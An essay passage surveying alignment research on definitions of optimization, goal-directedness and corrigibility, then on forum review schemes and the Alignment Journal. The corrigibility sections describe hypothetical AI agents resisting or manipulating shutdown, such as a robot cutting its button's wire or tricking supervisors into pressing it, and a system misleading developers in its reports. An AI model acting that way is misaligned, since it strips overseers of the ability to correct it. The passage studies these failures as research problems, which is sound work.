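Evan Hubinger and his co-authors cited Filan's bottle cap in their 2019 paper on learned optimization, and answered it with a definition based on a system's internal workings. They define an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it represents explicitly, which a bottle cap doesn't do. They seem to have made less use of Yudkowsky's measure. About eighty later posts and comments link to *Measuring Optimization Power*, including a follow-up by one co-author but none of the paper's own forum posts.

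*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) instead defines an optimizing system by its behavior as a whole, viewed from outside. Such a system tends to move from any state in a large set, the basin of attraction, to a much smaller set of target states, and still gets there if something disturbs it on the way. One example is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If you overwrite the guess while the program is running, it still reaches the right answer, whereas most programs would crash or print something wrong.

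Flint's definition excludes the bottle cap, because the water starts inside the bottle and stays there, and a molecule placed outside has no tendency to go back in. Flint refused to say whether the liver is an optimizer. He counted the person and the economy together as an optimizing system, but thought asking which part does the optimizing was like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting.

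Flint contrasted his definition, which depends on whether the system recovers from disturbances, with Yudkowsky's, which depends on how improbable the final state is. He also graded optimizing systems by how easily a tiny change can give them a new target. Changing a few numbers in a robot's memory can make it carry a vase somewhere else, but no tiny change will make a ball roll to a different part of a valley.

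A reviewer on the Alignment Forum accepted most of this but thought it added little, because mathematicians already study the same thing under the name "attractor", as Flint had said himself. The reviewer's more serious objection was that the definition leaves out learning, which lets an agent steer many different worlds without knowing beforehand which one it is in. Unless learning is required, the reviewer argued, pandemics and runaway global warming count as optimizers, and they need completely different solutions from dangerous AI. Another commenter pointed out that a program which solves an optimization problem in one step, by algebra, has no path along which it could recover.

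People did use the definition. Shah rewrote several standard arguments about AI risk in Flint's terms and reported which ones became simpler and which became hard to state. He found no natural way to say that a system is trying to do what people want, because the definition leaves out trying. In *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (Wentworth, 2021), Wentworth named both Yudkowsky and Flint as predecessors and turned their common idea into information theory. Suppose you invent a code in which state $x$ takes $-\log_2 Q(x)$ bits to write down, and choose $Q(x)$ proportional to $2^{u(x)}$, where $u(x)$ is how much you value the state. Then

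$$\text{expected length}=\text{constant}-E[u(x)],$$

so making the state of the world easier to describe in this code is the same as making it better on average. Two years later *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) reviewed several measures, beginning with Yudkowsky's. The AI safety group Dovetail has since restated the subject as movement up an ordering of states, in *Order-theoretic optimization*.

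Most of these authors read one another, and Filan's counterexamples led to better definitions. But nobody has persuaded the others to drop theirs, so a review of several measures was still useful fifteen years after the first measure.

### Goal-directedness: ruling out the empty answer

Many people once gave roughly this argument that a very intelligent AI would pursue goals. An agent whose choices are inconsistent will sometimes follow a strategy when another would never do worse and would sometimes do better. We shouldn't expect to notice such failures in an agent much smarter than us, so it will look to us as if it is maximizing the expected value of some utility function, which scores each outcome. A maximizer with a slightly wrong utility function could be catastrophic.

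Rohin Shah attacked this in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (Shah, 2018). Take any system at all, and let $h$ be everything that has happened so far and $a$ an action. Define

$$U(h,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the system would take action } a \text{ after } h\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The system maximizes this function perfectly because we made the function by copying its behaviour. A robot that only twitches is a perfect maximizer too. So we can't tell whether an agent has a goal in the ordinary sense from the fact that it looks like a maximizer. Shah didn't define that sense, and said that he was relying on "fuzzy intuitions".

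*Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed* (2019) called the argument technically sound but said it missed that a utility function might still be the simplest explanation of what a system does. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argued that pressure to be consistent would still push systems towards goals. Suppose a creature doesn't care whether it trades ten or fifteen blue balls for a red one. If it becomes more consistent, it will more likely settle on a rate of twelve than come to value one strange sequence of trades. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* adds Shah's first name as a subscript to "goal-directedness" to show whose sense of the word is meant.

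In January 2021 Adam Shimi, Michele Campolo and Joe Collman published a literature review that tried to find out what everyone meant. They drew on philosophy and neuroscience as well as forum posts, and extracted five tests for a definition:

- *Goals*: the possible goals can't include every utility function, which is Shah's point.
- *Explanation*: the more goal-directed a system is, the better an explanation by goals should predict it, compared with a mechanical one.
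- *Generalization*: the system should adapt when its surroundings change.
- *Far-sightedness*: it should consider longer-term consequences. This test came almost entirely from writing on AI alignment.
- *Efficiency*: it should reach its goal faster, though it needn't be good enough to succeed in every situation.

They then tried the tests on four proposals. Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which we treat something as having beliefs and desires when that helps us to predict it, did fairly well. Its main fault was that nobody had said exactly what counts as a better prediction. Shimi and colleagues thought one promising repair was to ask whether maximizing a utility function describes the system more efficiently than its mechanism does. Their other favourite was a formula by Vanessa Kosoy. A policy has goal-directed intelligence $g$ if, for some utility function $U$ and some prior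 beliefs $\zeta$, every policy $\pi'$ that does at least as well satisfies

$$K(\pi')\;\ge\; D_{KL}(\zeta_0\,\|\,\zeta)+K(U)+g.$$

$K$ is the length of the shortest program that describes something, and the term with $D_{KL}$ measures how far the beliefs are from a standard starting point. Matching the policy therefore takes at least $g$ more bits than describing the goal and the beliefs. This deals with Shah's trick because the utility function copied from the twitching robot is about as long as the robot's own program, which leaves no bits for $g$.

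Readers disagreed about the whole method. One commenter wanted to look for a definition that makes the arguments about AI risk work, and to conclude that the arguments are wrong if none exists. Shah expressed a similar preference in his newsletter. Shimi and colleagues replied that showing that no such definition exists would be extremely hard, and that if the arguments failed for what people actually seem to mean, that would be strong evidence against them. If authors disagree about what a definition is for, their definitions can continue to differ even if no one has made a mistake.

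The review had some effect. Within two months, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* (2021) started from the review's five properties and distinguished behaviour that looks goal-directed from internal mechanisms that are goal-directed.

### A measure from outside the forums

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, proposed a number called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. They start from Dennett's idea that a system has a goal to the extent that assuming the goal helps us to predict it. Their example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor that sees cheese on the left or the right. Given a utility function $U$, they consider a range of imaginary mice that pursue it with more or less skill:

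$$\pi_\beta(d\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta E[U\mid d,s]}}{\sum_{d'}e^{\beta E[U\mid d',s]}}.$$

Here $s$ is where the cheese is, $d$ is the direction the mouse takes, and a larger $\beta$ means a more reliable mouse. They pick the $\beta$ that best predicts the real mouse and ask how much better it does than guessing each of the $n$ available actions equally often:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_\beta\;E_\pi\!\left[\log\pi_\beta(d\mid s)-\log\tfrac1n\right].$$

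If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction scores −0.50 and guessing scores −0.69, so its MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum with two choices, and so does one that always runs away, because it is just as predictable. If you don't know the system's goal, you can take the highest score over a whole class of utility functions. MacDermott and colleagues tried this in a small simulated world with a cliff, and the scores fell towards zero as the agent's behaviour became more random.

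They responded carefully to earlier academic work. An earlier method by Zachary Kenton and colleagues finds an agent in the mouse example only if somebody has labelled some variables as "mechanisms", although the situation is the same without the labels. MEG doesn't need the labels, and it measures the degree of goal-directedness instead of giving a yes or no.

But the reference list contains no posts from LessWrong or the Alignment Forum. MacDermott and colleagues mention in a footnote that any policy maximizes some utility function made to fit it, and they avoid the problem by judging the system on its effects, not its own actions. Shah had raised the same problem, but the footnote doesn't cite him. They might have found it elsewhere, since Shah pointed to an earlier paper with the same construction. MacDermott certainly knew the forum discussion, because he had co-written *Towards Measures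 of Optimisation* the year before. So this is another case where a person carried ideas between the two literatures and the citations don't show it.

Other academics have since disagreed about whether such measures can work. Xu and Rivera, in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, objected that the most rigorous definitions are hard to compute in realistic settings and proposed an alternative. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) doubts that any such measure is objective, since it captures only how well a model we chose fits a system.

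### Four systems, five verdicts

The definitions are easier to compare if we apply them all to the same four things: a ball rolling in a bowl, a thermostat, a chess program that searches through moves, and the maze agent that learned to head for the corner instead of the cheese.

Suppose the ball could rest in 1,024 places if nothing pulled it down, and it ends up in the lowest. If we rank lower places as better, the result measures 10 bits. But gravity predicts every step, so under Yudkowsky's extra condition this doesn't count as optimization. The ball also doesn't search for anything. Under Flint's definition it is an optimizing system because it still reaches the bottom if you nudge it, but a weak one because it doesn't if you block its way. It fails the review's test of explanation, again because gravity predicts every step.

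Surprisingly, MEG gives the ball the full score of 0.69 if we treat the side of the bowl where it starts as the position of the cheese and the direction it rolls as its decision. The ball always rolls towards the bottom, like the mouse that never misses. It scores this high because MEG compares goals with random guessing, while Yudkowsky and the 2021 review compare them with the best mechanical explanation. MacDermott and colleagues warn that the result depends heavily on which variables you choose. One could also object that a ball doesn't make decisions, but a definition of goal-directedness was supposed, in large part, to help us decide what does. MacDermott and colleagues cite an older paper by Laurent Orseau and colleagues that does compare "agents" with "devices", so a fix may already exist.

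A thermostat that keeps a room at one of eight temperatures, out of 1,024 equally likely ones, scores 7 bits of optimization power. It is debatable whether the description "it turns the heating on below 20 degrees" makes talk of optimization unnecessary. The thermostat compares two numbers and doesn't search. Flint would count the thermostat, heater and room together as an optimizing system, since the temperature recovers after somebody opens a window. Turning the dial gives that system a new target. Dennett was happy to treat thermostats as having beliefs and desires, but a thermostat isn't far-sighted. Its maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is as high as possible for each decision.

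Suppose a player moving at random would beat the chess program's opponent once in a million games. Winning then counts as about 20 bits of optimization. The program searches explicitly, recovers from the opponent's moves, and is much easier to predict from its goal than from its code. Its MEG should be high, though calculating it exactly would be impractical.

The maze agent is the case that matters most for AI safety, and the definitions help with it least. The cheese was always in the corner during training, so "it wants the cheese" and "it wants the corner" get the same number of bits and the same MEG. The two goals predict different behavior only when the cheese is moved. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, citing the maze paper. Flint's definition fits the agent and its maze together, with the corner as the target, provided that the agent still reaches the corner after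 someone moves the agent. Finding out whether the network searches requires looking inside it.

| System | Yudkowsky, 2008 | Internal search, 2019 | Flint, 2020 | Review's tests, 2021 | MacDermott and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a bowl | 10 bits, but physics explains it better | No | Yes, weakly | No | Maximum |
| Thermostat | 7 bits, debatable | No | Yes, with the room | Partly | Maximum |
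| Chess program | About 20 bits | Yes | Yes, with the board and opponent | Mostly | High |
| Maze agent | Same for cheese and corner in training | Unknown | Probably, with the maze | Partly, for the corner | Same for cheese and corner in training |

All five approve of the chess program, which is the case nobody was unsure about.

### Corrigibility: the button

The MIRI paper that made corrigibility a research topic, by Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong in 2015, began with a broad idea. A corrigible system tolerates or assists its developers' attempts to change it, doesn't deceive them, and helps to keep safety measures working. Soares and colleagues then narrowed this to a system with a shutdown button and asked for a utility function that meets five conditions:

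- It makes the system shut down if someone presses the button.
- It gives the system no reason to prevent people from pressing it.
- It gives the system no reason to press the button itself or get someone else to.
- It makes the system pass on the shutdown behaviour to any new systems it builds.
- Otherwise, it makes the system pursue its normal goal.

The obvious approach is to give the system a normal utility function $U_N$ while nobody has pressed the button, and another, $U_S$, which favours shutting down, once somebody has. But if the system expects to score more from $U_N$, it will guard the button, and if it expects more from $U_S$, it will try to get the button pressed. Armstrong's suggestion was to add a payment that makes up the difference. For an action $a$, the payment after a press is

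$$\theta(a)=E[U_N\mid \text{not pressed},a]-E[U_S\mid\text{pressed},a].$$

If you add up the two cases, weighted by their probabilities, everything about the press cancels:

$$E[U\mid a]=E[U_N\mid\text{not pressed},a].$$

The system is now indifferent to whether anyone presses the button, but only because it plans as if nobody will. If the warehouse robot's shortest route runs through the wire behind its own button, the robot will cut the wire, because doing so saves one second of stacking and the formula includes no penalty for it.

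The formula also gives the robot a reason to interfere with the people at the button. Suppose it stacks 100 boxes on good days and 60 on days when deliveries are late, and the two kinds of day are equally common, so it averages 80. If it can trick the supervisor into pressing the button whenever deliveries are late, the days without a press are all good ones, and its expected score rises to 100 without its stacking any more boxes. Soares and colleagues showed that their proposals fell short and left the problem open. Holtman says he later filled in what was missing.

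The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved theorems about why the same problem is hard. Agents that meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to cause or prevent a press of the shutdown button, even if they must give up something they value, and patient agents will give up more. One of these conditions is that the agent has complete preferences, meaning that it either prefers one of any two options or values them exactly equally. Thornley proposed dropping that condition and building an agent that has preferences only between futures of the same length. It would rather stack 100 boxes than 60 before a shutdown at noon, but would have no preference between a shutdown at noon and one at midnight.

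This proposal draws on the dispute about goal-directedness. In 2023 Thornley co-wrote a post that links to Shah's and argues that no theorem forces an intelligent agent to have complete preferences. If he is right, designers could build intelligent agents with incomplete preferences. He and several colleagues have also trained simple agents in small simulated worlds, using a reward that discourages them from always choosing the same length of run. The agents learned to vary the length and still collected coins effectively.

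In a 2025 paper, Thornley proved that agents of this kind, given some further conditions, would maximize expected utility while ignoring how likely each length of run is. A robot that ignores the chance of a shutdown seems to have a reason to cut the wire if doing so saves a second whether the robot runs for an hour or a day. Thornley's argument assumes that resisting shutdown has some downside for the agent, which is plausible when resisting means fighting off engineers and less so when it is a side effect of taking a short cut.

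Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave a different answer in July 2025. He replaced the single utility function with five scores in strict order of priority: deferring to people, preserving their access to the switch, telling the truth, keeping side effects small and doing the task. Under this ordering, no amount of saved time could justify cutting the wire, provided the score for switch access covers the wire. Nayebi proved that the agent is corrigible in a simple game about an off switch, and that over many steps the chance of it violating corrigibility stays limited even if it learns each score slightly wrongly. He also proved that no general method can determine whether an agent modified by an attacker will ever violate corrigibility.

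Later that year Rubi Hudson published a way to modify a goal so that it doesn't reward avoiding changes. The system first predicts how much reward it would get if it could prevent changes without giving anything up, and its reward for accepting them depends on that prediction. Like Armstrong's compensating reward, this is meant to remove the gain from resisting.

These papers clearly address the same problem. They state conditions, show where earlier attempts broke them, and change one assumption at a time. There is still no agreed solution, and the proofs cover idealised agents, so they don't yet show how to train a large network to behave this way.

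### Corrigibility: the disposition

In a 2017 blog post, Christiano acknowledged the narrower discussion of off switches but said he was using "corrigibility" in the broadest possible sense. He wanted systems that help him find out whether he built the right AI, correct his mistakes, stay informed and keep control of his resources. His main argument was that a roughly corrigible system will want to help its developers make it more corrigible, so small initial errors would tend to shrink. He called this a broad basin of attraction, an image Flint used three years later to define optimization.

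A shutdown button isn't enough for this, because a system could obey it perfectly while giving its developers misleading reports, so that they never have a reason to press it. Soares and colleagues had included honesty in their broad description, so Christiano was developing a part of the 2015 idea that the five conditions left out. But a proof that an agent doesn't interfere with its button doesn't show whether small errors would shrink.

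Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, tried in 2024 to define the broad idea more precisely. He argued that developers should make corrigibility an AI's only goal, because correction will sometimes interfere with any other goal. In his account, the system treats itself as a possibly flawed tool and works to give the people in charge the power to fix it. If they want boxes stacked, it stacks boxes because they asked, not because it values stacked boxes. Harms attempted a formula based on how much the outcome depends on what those people value, but put the word "faux" in the title of the post that presents it. He also wrote a post about existing work on corrigibility, which even links to Shah's argument about coherence.

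One difficulty with the proposal is that training only approximates what developers want. If it produces a system with corrigibility as its main goal and several unintended goals, Harms has to rely on Christiano's claim that errors shrink. Nobody has tested that claim on a system capable of seriously resisting correction.

### One concept or several

A dispute may be only verbal if each side could accept the other's verdict. Flint and Hubinger could both agree that a ball settles at the bottom of a bowl and that it contains no search. Flint's definition describes where a system ends up, while Hubinger's describes how it gets there. A safety researcher may need to know both, and the only remaining disagreement is over which one to call "optimization".

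Yudkowsky's measure and Flint's definition differ less, because both describe results. Flint's definition handles Filan's bottle cap example better, which is progress, but it lacks the convenient measurement in bits that Yudkowsky's provides and has trouble with programs that find the answer in one step.

Goal-directedness is closer to a real dispute. If a ball in a bowl gets the maximum score, either the measure is wrong or the word no longer refers to the systems people were worried about. Contributors agree that fitting some utility function is no evidence of a goal. The 2021 review made this the first test, and MacDermott and colleagues designed around it. To say what goal-directedness is, people have mostly distinguished several kinds. Carlsmith separates "clean" goal-directedness, which suggests a distinct goal served by a general planning ability, from a "messy" kind in which motives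 and abilities are tangled together. LessWrong's *Goal-Directedness* describes an "implicit" kind, in which an agent with no internal representation of a goal still pushes its surroundings towards certain states. These labels help as long as writers use them. Otherwise an argument can establish implicit goal-directedness and then assume far-sighted planning, and a reader who knows only one definition won't notice the switch.

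The definition of narrow corrigibility has progressed more than those of goal-directedness and optimization, probably because the 2015 paper stated its conditions precisely enough for people to show that a proposal didn't meet them. The broad version has no such list, so two people can both claim to have described it without either being able to show that the other is wrong. An author who writes "corrigible" without saying which version they mean could easily make a theorem about a shutdown button seem to prove something about an AI's character.

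## Whether review, curation and synthesis have worked

A newcomer who reads a theorem about corrigibility needs to know which sense of the word it uses and whether anyone has found a flaw in it. Working that out alone can take weeks, and the next newcomer has to do it again. Since 2018, forum contributors have tried several ways to do this work once and record the answers. Most relied on a few busy volunteers, and some ended when the volunteers ran out of time.

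### Summaries, surveys and explanations

Rohin Shah started the Alignment Newsletter in 2018 and published it weekly for much of its run. He summarised new papers and posts and gave his own opinions separately. The newsletter lapsed, he revived it in mid-2022, and it soon lapsed again. In the 2023 discussion about reviewing alignment posts, one commenter wanted LessWrong to hire someone part-time to write a similar newsletter, and thought the job didn't need Shah's level of competence. Another replied that it takes very rare skills, because summarising well is hard and having a useful opinion about each paper is harder.

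Gavin's 2023 list of research agendas has lasted better, perhaps because a team shares the work. It became an annual survey, and the third edition covers the year to 30 November 2025. Arb Research processed every alignment paper on arXiv, all the Alignment Forum's posts and a year of Twitter. The team collected more than 2,000 links and kept about 700 to 800, sorted by agenda. More than thirty researchers commented, including Wentworth, Kosoy and Turner. The team published its data and code, and keeps a "graveyard" of agendas it knows to be inactive.

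The graveyard is a partial answer to Gavin's complaint that the field has almost no ratchet. It helps newcomers avoid joining dead projects, but an entry saves much more time if it also explains what went wrong. The compilers say they aren't specialists in most of the subjects and spent only about two hours on each entry, which is enough to describe an agenda but not to check a proof. They also write that they mostly capture work already clear enough to turn into a paper, so they probably miss some of the early conceptual work that critics worry about. Nobody seems to have measured how many researchers start from the survey. With three editions available, somebody could now count how many agendas disappear each year and test Gavin's claim that they had "changed completely".

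A wiki tag page on LessWrong collects posts on one subject under a short description that users can edit, and readers vote on how relevant each post is. This helps people find posts, and a good description can separate two senses of a word. But a list sorted by those votes can't show that one post refutes another.

Distillation, or rewriting research so that more people can use it, requires a deep understanding of the work. In 2022 John Wentworth published a call for distillers, and students at Berkeley ran a contest for explanations of alignment research. Any later research is hard to trace to the contest, but the contributions of individual explainers are clearer. Magdalena Wache, for example, first explained finite factored sets and then helped extend them.

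Explanations can also go wrong without the author knowing. After one contributor co-wrote a post explaining why quantum computing would not help with alignment, several readers asked him why he thought it would. He wanted someone to review the post and tell him where the explanation had failed.

### Voting on last year's posts

The LessWrong Review is the longest-running of these schemes. Each December since 2019, users have reassessed posts from the previous calendar year. They hold a preliminary vote, write reviews of the posts that did well, and then vote again. The site displays the top fifty or so prominently for a year, and for the first few rounds the team printed winning posts as books. Voters have had at least a year to find out whether a post was useful, which karma can't take into account. The team also runs prediction markets on whether a new post will reach the top fifty, in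 the hope of rewarding authors sooner for lasting work.

The review covers everything on LessWrong, not just alignment. In the round that ended in early 2023, users nominated 88 alignment posts, and the team published a separate ranking by Alignment Forum members. Users could also nominate work from outside the site, but the team admitted that it had barely advertised this option.

Some reviews are substantial. The objection that Flint's definition of optimization leaves out learning came from the review process. A LessWrong developer said that reviewing MIRI's published conversations had suggested new directions for his work, though this is one person's self-report. The final vote is less useful for building on earlier work, because a ranking doesn't show which of a post's claims held up.

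The delay is also a problem for technical work. The annual review would not have reached Wentworth and Lorell's false theorem until the end of 2026, more than a year after Gillen and Harwood refuted it. A member of LessWrong's team suggested in 2023 that checks of the details are probably most useful soon after publication, while judgments about a post's importance can wait two years.

### Reviews that nobody had time to write

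In 2021, Shimi, Collman and Perret, in *Reviews for the Alignment Forum*, tried to work out how alignment posts should be peer reviewed by reviewing some themselves. They planned to write in-depth reviews, ask authors and readers whether the reviews had helped, and draw up guidelines that the forum could adopt. Members of LessWrong's team supported the project, but it was unofficial.

The reviewers asked the forum what to review, and the answers suggest that authors wanted criticism. One theorist offered several of his own posts and invited readers to attack them, even by arguing that the whole frame was wrong. He wanted authors to be able to ask for this kind of criticism when they were confident, and readers to give more weight to posts that survived it. He didn't want it to become the normal response to rough ideas. Another contributor offered a post that had never received any feedback.

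A third suggestion concerned Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that behaviour alone doesn't reveal what people want. The contributor thought the argument was widely accepted but bad, and he wanted a third person to judge it. Someone else in the same thread complained that researchers still underrated the result. A careful reviewer could have done a lot of good, because others were already building on the proof.

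One researcher also raised the issue of consent, arguing that journals keep reviews private for good reasons. The researcher said that friends will actually read a review on the forum, and that a public review may discourage authors who already fear losing reputation. The reviewers thought that anyone who publishes on an open research forum should value a thoughtful review, but they agreed that notifying authors first was good policy.

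The project lasted less than a year. By January 2022 one of the team described it as "dead at the moment", because none of the researchers had enough time for reviews of that depth. The forum never adopted guidelines from it, and in 2023 the site's developers were still asking what a review process should look like.

The same month another contributor tried something much cheaper. At a weekly online meeting of researchers, Vanessa Kosoy had mentioned that a long post of hers and Diffractor's had received no comments in more than five weeks. The post introduced the version of infra-Bayesianism that David Matolcsi would criticise in 2023. *Promising posts on AF that have fallen through the cracks* listed this and other posts that met four conditions:

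- at least 20 karma
- no comments or links from other people on the Alignment Forum
- more than two weeks old
- original research, not an announcement

The contributor had looked through only about 200 posts, so the list was a sample. Some of the posts may have been so simple that nobody had anything to add, but one reader of Kosoy's post said he had wanted to study it, put it off because of the dense new notation, and forgotten about it. He thought it would have helped if someone else had commented with a summary of what they had understood.

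Readers proposed a "needs feedback" tag that would return a post to the front page until it got feedback. They suggested limiting authors to two or three tagged posts at a time, or having them give up some of their own karma in exchange for comments. They also discussed whether a hasty comment is better than none, and the contributor who made the list thought it usually was.

Kosoy's post did eventually get serious criticism from Matolcsi, but only after he had studied the theory for several months in a training programme. A tag could not have provided that preparation, so for work this difficult the programme probably did more to produce that criticism than any reminder would have.

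### The 2023 argument over an alignment review

The developer who proposed using the LessWrong Review for alignment posts said many people in the field had told him they wanted more review. He had hesitated to build anything official, partly because a pre-paradigmatic field has trouble agreeing on quality standards. He saw the existing review as a test and a stopgap.

Sebastian Farquhar gave the fullest case for going further. He expected review to catch some errors, help readers find the most important results, push authors to think and write more clearly, and make research easier for other groups to use. The last benefit matters most for whether the theory builds on itself. Someone from another group who reviewed "Trellis Goals" would have to ask what $D$ means for a language model, and the author would have to answer in terms that both groups understand.

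Shah had often complained that alignment work was confused, but he was not optimistic that review would fix it. Reviewers would have to reason better than the authors, he argued, and he thought that unlikely. He expected them to repeat old disagreements about whether the work mattered, and to be bad at the details, because forum commenters already were and because many of them didn't know enough machine learning to judge a paper in it. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research agreed.

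One reply was that reviewers don't have to make fewer mistakes than authors, only different ones. Suppose an author leaves ten mistakes in a post, and a generally weaker reviewer has a one in five chance of noticing each. On average the reviewer still finds two. The argument fails if the reviewer learned the subject from the same posts as the author, since the reviewer may then miss all ten. It also leaves out the time authors lose answering objections that are wrong. Shah accepted that he had overstated his case, but he still didn't expect reviewers to catch much.

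Readers have found mistakes in Wentworth's work, which is evidence against that prediction, but those readers chose the work themselves and clearly cared about it. A busy researcher who agreed to review one of 88 nominated posts might not have read as closely.

Another participant proposed splitting each review into one part on whether the work matters and another on its details, hoping to get detailed comments from people with different outlooks. The participant admitted that a specialist in agent foundations might have little to say about the details of an interpretability paper. Shah replied that academic reviewers already spend most of their effort on the details. They can judge importance quickly by confirming that a paper is new and addresses a problem the field has accepted. Alignment researchers have no such agreement, which helps explain why their reviews might get stuck on importance.

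A member of LessWrong's team thought Shah's position was self-defeating. Shah and Shlegeris presumably believed that they reasoned better than the writers who frustrated them, so the field had at least two competent reviewers. Shah answered that he did review work, mostly in private. The question was whether public reviews were worth such people's time, and the team member conceded that he wasn't sure either.

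Others thought researchers should work directly on the recurring disagreements. One commenter guessed that many researchers gave their opponents a 5% to 25% chance of being largely right. The commenter thought this was too high to ignore and suggested that leading researchers spend up to six months working only on the disagreements. Shah had already spent about that long on them and thought the difficulty was finding an approach that made progress.

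### Farquhar's journal and the fear of dividing attention

Farquhar had been considering a journal for alignment research that would pay for careful reviews. Authors could submit a Google document, editors would reject unsuitable papers within a week, and first reviews would arrive within two weeks. In his ideal version, people would also bet on a paper's eventual impact, and the journal would give more weight to reviewers whose bets had made money.

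A commenter who agreed with most of this objected to a separate journal because it would divide attention. Researchers already had to follow preprints, company blogs and personal sites, and the commenter wanted all of it to flow into LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where somebody could pay for reviews directly. Farquhar sympathised but thought starting something new wouldn't be very hard. He had once helped try to reform OpenReview, the website many machine-learning conferences use for reviewing, and it had become too complicated for the engineers available. Another participant had heard several people suggest journals or conferences that never happened, because nobody knew how to run one and everybody was busy.

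### Proceedings

The organisers of ILIAD, the conference on alignment theory that impressed Wentworth, were the first to try it on a small scale. After their 2024 meeting of about 120 people, they reviewed and released nine workshop papers. ILIAD (2025) reports that the process took more than eight months, and the organisers now think it should take two at most. They had asked each submitting author to review two other papers, chosen at random, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. It was also hard to apply a consistent standard. But enough people submitted papers, which had been the main doubt, and the organisers thought the quality was good.

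The organisers of the proceedings for the 2025 conference ODYSSEY offered reviewers $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one. They offered one reviewer of each accepted paper another $100 to write a "reviewer abstract", which appears beside the author's own and explains the paper's strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work, to help people decide whether to read it. Riedel, MacKinlay and colleagues reported the first results in *An Alignment Journal* in April 2026. Reviewing cost about $850 per paper on average, for two or three reviews and the abstract. The first reports arrived promptly, but replies after the conference were slow, so the deadline may have motivated reviewers as much as the money did. The organisers had worried that authors and reviewers would fight over the abstracts, but very few did. At the time of the report, the organisers had not yet paid the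 reviewers or asked them what they thought.

The organisers published three of the abstracts as examples. One is for a paper in which Abram Demski asks when an agent that uses updateless decision theory would want to rewrite itself. Such an agent follows the plan it would have chosen before learning its particular situation. Demski's formalism draws on Critch's boundaries and Garrabrant's finite factored sets, so the paper does build on other researchers' work, although Demski and Garrabrant had worked together for years.

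The reviewer, Daniel Herrmann, thought Demski's most significant contribution might be his definition of a fair decision problem, one that doesn't penalise an agent for anything except its pattern of decisions. Herrmann warned that the theorems rest on strong assumptions and that the proofs may seem anticlimactic. He also noted that the formalism doesn't distinguish between two copies of an agent making one observation each and a single agent making only one of two possible observations. That suits updateless theories better than their rivals, which limits the framework's use for judging between them. A newcomer would need a long time to work this out from the paper.

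Another example accompanies a paper by John Dunbar and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. They propose a type of neural network for testing a conjecture from the Alignment Research Center. The conjecture is, very roughly, that if a system has a property too unlikely to be a coincidence, there is a short explanation for it. The anonymous reviewer described the mathematics as a fairly straightforward but useful extension of known results. Readers can learn from this how much of the work is new, which forum authors are rarely required to say. The organisers chose these examples to show the format's value, so the rest may not be as good.

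### The Alignment Journal

Something close to Farquhar's idea now exists in the Alignment Journal, which Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay manage. The journal's first announcement described researchers' time as the scarce resource and unpaid reviewing as a mistake. One proposed pay scale starts at $100 plus $20 a page, doubles that for an excellent review, and adds $100 for each week that the review beats a four-week deadline. Being chosen for the reviewer abstract adds $300. An excellent review of a 20-page paper, delivered two weeks early and chosen for the abstract, would earn $1,500. The four-week deadline is longer than Farquhar wanted but much shorter than at most journals.

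The Alignment Journal's founders consider an average of about $3,000 a paper reasonable for review, since they estimate that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce. At that price, reviewing all 88 alignment posts in the LessWrong round would have cost about $264,000. But money alone won't secure independent review for every framework. Kosoy is one of the eight senior editors, and there are very few other people an editor could ask to independently review a paper on infra-Bayesianism.

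Kosoy is well known on the forums, as is Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the research group Timaeus. Other senior editors work at MIT, Stanford and University College London. ILIAD's organisers had said that academics find alignment work sloppy and uninformed by earlier literature, while alignment researchers find academia slow and academics reluctant to drop failed approaches. Having editors from both groups may help with this.

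According to the Alignment Journal's statement of scope, a submission should make a claim that would still matter if any particular model or dataset disappeared. A conceptual argument qualifies if it is "precise enough to be wrong". "Trellis Goals" might qualify because of its definition of $D$, but an essay that used only the climbing plant probably wouldn't. It is less clear how the journal will treat speculative philosophy. When a reader asked, the journal's team replied that they had been discussing the question a lot and would welcome a list of good examples.

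Authors must put a version on a recognised preprint server, so a forum post alone isn't enough. The editors make exceptions for types of paper that a server refuses, which should help survey authors now that arXiv won't take unpublished surveys. The editors reject surveys "without deep synthesis", but ILIAD's organisers had said they would love a paper comparing the definitions of "agent" in academic work and on the Alignment Forum. Someone could write a similar paper about "corrigible".

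The journal's plans partly address the worry about attention. It will list papers under review publicly and let any researcher volunteer to review one, with an editor deciding whether to accept. That keeps an advantage of forums, where the people who comment are usually those who were interested. But the journal still adds another place to look, and a paper it publishes can't appear in any other journal or conference. It also risks overlapping with other projects. The Unjournal, which pays experts to evaluate research publicly, asked its team in *Team Discussion* (2026) whether it could cover technical AI safety without duplicating the Alignment Journal.

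By summer 2026 the journal's editors had only begun inviting selected authors to submit, so it is too early to know whether researchers will use what it publishes. The founders acknowledged that the journal could fail or become a bottleneck where people chase status. They promised to publish turnaround times, reviewers' workloads and authors' satisfaction, which the earlier schemes mostly didn't record.

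### Review by language models

Language models could make checking much cheaper, and the best evidence comes from large conferences. The Alignment Journal's survey of the subject describes a trial at the AI conference AAAI-26, where all 22,977 papers in full review received one clearly labelled AI review with no score. Each review cost less than a dollar. In 5,834 survey responses, people rated the AI reviews above human ones on six of nine measures of quality, most of all for finding technical errors, raising new points and suggesting better presentation. About 47% of reviewers said the AI had caught something humans would struggle to catch, and about 49% said it had missed something humans would catch. Only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation.

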